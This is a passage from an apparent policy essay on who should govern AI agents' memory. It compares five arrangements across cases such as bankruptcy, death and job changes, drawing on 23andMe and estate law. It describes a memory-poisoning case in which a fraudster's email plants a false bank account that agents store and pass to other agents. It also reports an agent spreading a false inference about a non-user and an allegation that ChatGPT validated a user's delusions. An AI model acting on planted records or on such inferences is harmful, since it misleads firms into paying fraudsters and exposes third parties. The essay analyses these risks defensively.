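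Some matters should be beyond any vote. The Data Governance Act's introductory text states that GDPR rights are personal and that people can't waive them. A majority therefore couldn't sign away Priya's right to see or erase her data. The cooperative's rules should also forbid it to open a member's intimate records for research or profit unless that member agrees. Members who dislike a decision should be able to leave with their records without paying a penalty.

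Daniel has no vote because he isn't a member. The act suggests that a cooperative could help resolve conflicts over data that relates to several people, but only when those people are members. Siddarth's observation that people create data together is a good reason to consult non-members too. The simplest protection is to keep records about identifiable non-members out of shared memory and to give people like Daniel a way to complain without joining.

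### Paying for the work

Membership dues are the simplest source of income, according to *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022). If a memory cooperative cost as much to run as the $3 million trust, 100,000 members would each pay $30 a year. But the cooperative would need much of that money before it had that many members.

Cooperatives also struggle to raise money from investors, who can't buy control. Axios reported in 2021 that The Drivers Cooperative, a driver-owned ride-hailing company in New York, had raised only about $300,000, mostly as debt, in an industry where venture capital had paid for years of price cuts. Public money could help. The June compromise text on the Digital Omnibus would let governments support data intermediaries that are legally separate from them.

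Selling data is riskier. The Data Governance Act's introductory text warns against business models that encourage people to share more than is in their interest, and a yearly payment to members could do that. A member who needed $50 might vote to sell records that others wanted to keep private. The cooperative could sell lessons that don't identify anyone, but it should spend the proceeds on lower dues and better security, so that members don't earn more by revealing more.

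The cooperative also needs expertise that an election may not provide. A popular board member may not know how to test an agent for loyalty or recognize a poisoned record. If the board hires engineers to do this, it has to rely on their judgment. An outside auditor could test the engineers' work each year and report directly to the members.

Growth can also separate members from the technology they are supposed to control. In *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) traces how The Drivers Cooperative's efforts to grow led to a split between its members and its platform. The study draws on 16 interviews and six months of observation at one company, so other cooperatives may fare better. But if a memory cooperative let a technology partner own its software and hold its encryption keys, its elected board could have no control over the memory. The board should keep the keys, and its contract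 with the partner should let it move the whole store to another company.

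## How would each arrangement handle the same five events?

The five arrangements differ most when a provider goes bankrupt, a user dies or an employee changes jobs, because someone then has to decide who holds the memory next. They differ less when the agent makes a false inference, because the outcome depends more on whether anyone notices the mistake.

The five events are:

- Maya's agent wrongly infers that Daniel is having chemotherapy, and mentions "his treatment" when it declines a dinner invitation from his brother. Daniel had only been driving a friend to the hospital.
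- A fraudster emails 30 small firms a false account number for Alder Paper. Their agents save it, and the design firm's agent passes it on to the accountant's agent.
- The provider goes bankrupt, and its customers' memory is one of the most valuable things it has left to sell.
- Tom dies. His sister is his executor, the person who settles his estate, and she needs to find the money he left with betting sites. The agent's memory also contains what he told it about her.
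- Elena, a designer, leaves the design firm for a competitor. Her agent knows when her daughter's school day ends, how the firm calculates its prices, and which product a client plans to launch in the fall.

The comparison assumes sensible rules, under which ownership is limited, users can't waive the provider's duty of loyalty, and the trustee or cooperative controls access to separate stores. An asterisk marks a result that rests mainly on existing law. The other results are inferences from how each arrangement would work, and their times are rough estimates.

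| Event | Provider control today | User ownership | Provider loyalty | Independent trustee | Cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False inference | Maya edits the record at once. In Europe, Daniel can demand a correction, normally within a month.* | Maya decides, at once. Owning the record gives Daniel no say. | The provider finds and corrects every copy within days, but answers only to Maya. | The trustee corrects it within days, and acts for Daniel too if he is a beneficiary. | Maya decides. Staff help her if she asks. |
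| Planted record | The provider can suspend it for all its customers in minutes, but has no clear duty to look for it. | Each firm must hear about it and search its own records, which takes days or weeks. | Same speed and reach as today, with a duty to look and to warn. | The trustee suspends it for all its members within hours, whichever agents they use. | Staff do the same, if members agreed to such searches in advance. |
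| Bankruptcy or sale | A judge can approve a sale in about three months without asking each user.* | Users reclaim their records ahead of creditors, if they file a claim in time. | The duty binds the buyer only if the statute says so. | The trustee cuts off the provider within a day, but old copies may be sold. | Same as the trustee, though members also need protection if the cooperative fails. |
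| User's death | Tom's instructions come first, then the provider's terms. Disclosure can take 60 days.* | His sister can open what is on his own devices at once, unless he forbade it.* | The provider stops the agent and follows Tom's wishes, if its duty outlasts him. | The trustee releases what the estate needs within days. | The person Tom named gets his private records. |
| Employee leaves | Whoever controls the account decides that day. A court can later order secrets returned or deleted.* | Elena and the firm may both claim ownership, and a court takes months to decide. | The provider owes loyalty to both, so it freezes what they dispute. | The trustee divides the records within days, if both sides accepted it beforehand. | An independent panel divides them within weeks. |

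### A mistake about someone who isn't a user

Under any of the arrangements, Maya can fix the record within minutes once she knows about it, but she may not find out until Daniel's brother calls. Nobody can unsend the agent's message, so the best remedy is a second message explaining that the agent was wrong, which Maya should write herself.

Today Maya has to look for any summaries that repeat the mistake. The main effect of a duty of loyalty would be to make the provider find them for her, along with anything else the agent did because of the record.

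Daniel's position varies more. Like European law, California's privacy law gives residents a right to correct records about them. That right can cover inferences, and a company normally has 45 days to respond. But to use it, Daniel has to know that the record exists and which company has it. Only a trust that made him a beneficiary would give someone the job of protecting him.

### Reach and speed against a planted record

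Suppose 12 of the 30 firms use the same provider. The provider can suspend the false account number for all 12 within minutes, but not for the other 18. A trustee with eight of the firms as members can suspend it for those eight, even if they use eight different agents. If every firm owned its memory and kept it separately, each would have to receive a warning, believe it and search its own records, and some would probably pay the fraudster before they had done so.

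Suspending a record quickly is risky because fraudsters can send false warnings too. Someone could stop Alder Paper from getting paid by reporting its real account as fake. If a provider believed the report, it would block payments from 12 firms, whereas an owner who believed it would block only its own. Whoever suspends the record should therefore check with the supplier straight away.

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from IBM, proposes that memory software quarantine doubtful records as well as add, merge or reject them. It also notes that several parties write to an agent's memory, including the agent itself, its user, other agents and the organization. Without a record of where each memory came from, the accountant's agent might treat the design firm's copy as independent confirmation of the fraudster's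 email.

No arrangement would recover money the fraudster has already moved, but a duty of care could require the provider to compensate firms that paid the fraudster after the provider had ignored a warning. Firms that held their own memory would have no such claim, unless a trustee or cooperative had taken on the job of warning them.

### What a bankruptcy judge can sell

The closest precedent is 23andMe, a DNA-testing company with about 13 million customers that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale of substantially all the company's assets, including customers' genetic data, in *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (2025). The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit headed by 23andMe's co-founder. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reports a price of $305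 million.

How far US bankruptcy law protects customers' data in such a sale depends largely on the company's own privacy policy. If the policy forbids transferring personal information to outsiders, a sale that breaks it needs a review by an independent privacy ombudsman and the judge's approval. A company whose policy allows such transfers avoids this requirement. 23andMe at first planned to do without an ombudsman, and the law firm White and Williams thinks the company had a legal basis for this. According to Guerrini and McGuire (2025), 23andMe later agreed to have an ombudsman examine the buyer's security, the costs and benefits to customers, and whether the sale fit 23andMe's privacy policies and the law.

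The ombudsman was Neil Richards, who with Woodrow Hartzog had proposed a duty of loyalty for privacy law. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025) reports that he couldn't "conclude with certainty" that the sale was consistent with what 23andMe had told its customers, and that he recommended asking them for "separate, affirmative consent". Walsh called the sale of genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers had not banned it, according to Michigan Public (2025). He found that 23andMe didn't need new consent and, according to Cybersecurity Law Report, rejected Richards's recommendations. The opinion's headings show that these included a fiduciary duty and protections for deceased customers.

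More than 30 states had objected. MedTech Dive reports that five of them, including California and Texas, said their genetic-privacy laws required opt-in consent. A district judge then found that California had failed to show a violation, and noted that its residents could still delete their data. The Utah Attorney General's Office says the buyer confirmed that customers could still delete their data and opt out of research.

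A bankrupt AI provider's users would probably have less protection than 23andMe's customers did. The states that objected in that case could cite genetic-privacy statutes, and there are no comparable laws for agent memory. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information also centers on names, contact details and other facts that could be used to identify or contact someone. "User prefers aisle seats" may fall outside it, though the email address on the account would not. Users would also lose more by deleting their data, because a 23andMe customer can take another DNA test, while someone who deletes years of agent memory without exporting it has to start again.

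Under user ownership, the bankrupt company couldn't sell the records, but its license to use them might still pass to the buyer unless users canceled it before the sale closed, and many people ignore legal notices.

Provider loyalty is weakest in a bankruptcy because the company also has to consider its creditors. Walsh wrote that the sale might raise enough to pay all of 23andMe's creditors, including customers harmed by an earlier data breach. Selling everyone's data would therefore help compensate some of the people whose data was sold. A statute could settle the conflict by attaching the duty of loyalty to the records, so that any buyer would owe it too.

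A trustee or cooperative could revoke the provider's access and connect its members to another agent. The buyer might still get the provider's old logs if the provider had broken its promise to delete records after each task. If the cooperative itself went bankrupt, its members wouldn't have the automatic protection against creditors that a trust gives, so its contracts should state that the members own the stored records.

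An ordinary takeover involves even fewer checks. If another company buys the provider's shares, the provider remains the same legal entity with the same contracts, and no bankruptcy judge or ombudsman reviews the deal. A trustee or cooperative could prepare for this by reserving the right in its contract to end the provider's access if the provider changes owners.

### Who gets a dead user's memory?

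The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) is a model law on digital records after death. Most US jurisdictions have adopted it, according to the American Heart Association's estate-planning guide, *Digital Assets and Online Legacy*. Under the act, instructions the user gave through a company's online tool take priority, provided the user could change them at any time. A will or similar document comes next, and then the company's terms of service. The company has 60 days to comply once the executor has sent the paperwork.

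Google lets users choose who can download their data if their account is inactive for a long time. But the blog veda.ng found that Google's help pages don't list Gemini's memory among that data. It also found no procedure for a user's death at OpenAI or Anthropic. Tom's will therefore matters, but he may not have mentioned his agent in it.

If he didn't, and the provider's terms don't deal with the question, his sister can get his digital records by default, except for the content of messages that federal communications-privacy law protects, such as emails. She needs Tom's consent or a court order to get that content. It isn't settled whether the exception covers AI chats.

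In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI, which tried to keep her ChatGPT logs sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs released with narrow exceptions, including advice on making weapons. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports her finding that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT.

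If later courts decide the act doesn't apply, Tom's sister could probably get his chats by default. This is an inference from the model law, since Corley was deciding whether to seal court documents, not what an executor can demand.

Tom's sister might be able to get inferred memories even more easily than chats. The model law defines protected content as information about a communication that the user sent or received. Tom arguably neither sent nor received a note that the software wrote for its own use, such as "User hides his losses from his sister", although the provider could argue that the note reveals the meaning of his messages. If that argument failed, his sister could read the agent's conclusions about their relationship but might need a court order to see the conversations behind them. Tom would still have some protection. The provider could limit disclosure to records he could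 have opened himself, and it wouldn't have to hand over anything he had deleted.

User ownership could give the executor the quickest access and Tom the least privacy. If he kept the memory on his laptop, the model law would let his sister open it without asking any company, unless his will forbade it.

A trustee could be more selective. If the trustee had opened the storage account itself, the model law would treat it as the original user and entitle it to everything in the account, including messages, without separate consent from Tom. The trustee could then find the betting accounts and give his sister only the details of those accounts. A cooperative could ask members to name a recipient on a form when they join. If it kept the form separate from its terms of service and let members change their choice, the form would probably count as an online tool and override a will.

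The model law imposes duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on the executor, not on the provider. A statute on provider loyalty should therefore state that the duty continues after the user dies. It should also require the provider to suspend the agent's standing permissions once it learns of the death, or Tom's agent might keep paying his subscriptions. His sister, as executor, can't let the agent keep writing to betting sites as Tom, because the model law forbids executors to impersonate the user.

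Sometimes the person who needs the memory isn't an heir. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his delusions about her. His own estate brought a separate federal case, which a judge allowed to proceed in April 2026, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The model law helps only those who represent the dead user, so it could help his estate but not hers, which would have to seek the records through its lawsuit. Under user ownership, Soelberg's heir might want to delete those records, which a trustee would have less reason to do.

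### Elena's last day

Existing law treats Elena's records differently depending on what they contain. Nobody else has a good claim to her daughter's school hours. Under the test in Terms.Law's *Noncompetes, NDAs And AI-Enhanced Job Hopping* (2025), the pricing method is the firm's trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and if the firm made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The firm's contract with its client probably requires it to keep the product launch confidential.

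What the agent learned about doing Elena's job is harder to classify. An employee can normally take her general skills to a new employer, but the law firm Akerman says it is largely unresolved what she can take when AI tools have blurred those skills with company information. Courts have long disagreed even about secrets that people simply remember. On the strictest view, deliberately memorizing a secret and using it for a competitor can be illegal. Judges may be even stricter about an agent, because it keeps an exact copy that they can order someone to delete.

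Under provider control, the outcome in practice depends mostly on who holds the account. If the firm runs it, Elena can lose access on her last day while the firm keeps the school schedule. If the account is hers, she leaves with everything. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that memory-export functions allow "wholesale knowledge transfer" in summarized form. It adds that an employee can extract a secret through many harmless-looking questions, which won't trigger alerts designed for large downloads.

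A firm that let staff use personal accounts might also struggle to prove that it had protected its secrets. In *Heppner*, the case about a defendant's use of the public version of Claude, the court found that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with public AI platforms (Mondaq). The case concerned legal privilege, but a court could apply the same reasoning to trade secrets. Elena's new employer, a competitor, is also at risk, because it may receive a stolen secret without anyone intending it if her agent suggests her old firm's pricing method (tianpan.co, 2026).

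Under user ownership, Elena and the firm would first argue about who the owner is. Beck Reed Riden, another law firm, found no reported case on who owns a trade secret that an AI system generated. It thinks the most likely owner is the user or company that deploys the system, which could mean either Elena or the firm. Even if Elena owned the records, trade-secret law would stop her from using the firm's pricing method for a competitor.

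A duty of loyalty would give the provider conflicting obligations to the firm that pays for the agent and the employee who confided in it. When two of a lawyer's clients end up in a dispute, the lawyer generally has to stop acting for at least one of them, but a provider that did the same would still have the memory. It should give each side what is clearly theirs and freeze the rest until the two sides agree or a court decides.

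Sorting the records is much easier if the software has separated them from the start. Jayaram and colleagues propose separate spaces for a user, team or project, with records private by default. Elena's school schedule would then never enter the firm's space. A trustee could divide the labeled records quickly and examine only the mixed ones. But the trustee of a trust set up for Elena alone would have no duty to the firm, so both sides would need to accept the trustee before she left.

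The design firm has a fair claim to the agent's working knowledge as well as to its own secrets. Zinner (2026) argues in *Owned AI* that a company can keep every file and still lose the working knowledge behind its files, such as which correction became a rule. The firm might need the agent's notes on why the client rejected three earlier logos. Elena could reasonably keep a general lesson, such as showing clients fewer options, if it leaves out the client's name.

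Under the cooperative, the worst outcome would be for the pricing method to reach shared memory. If Elena's agent had proposed it as a lesson and the reviewers had approved it, the agents of 100,000 members could have copied it. A secret that widely known loses its legal protection, and withdrawing the record wouldn't restore it. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* warns that such disclosures can be nearly impossible to undo, and agents add to the risk because many keep memory and logs. The cooperative should therefore refuse lessons from workplace accounts unless the employer has approved them.
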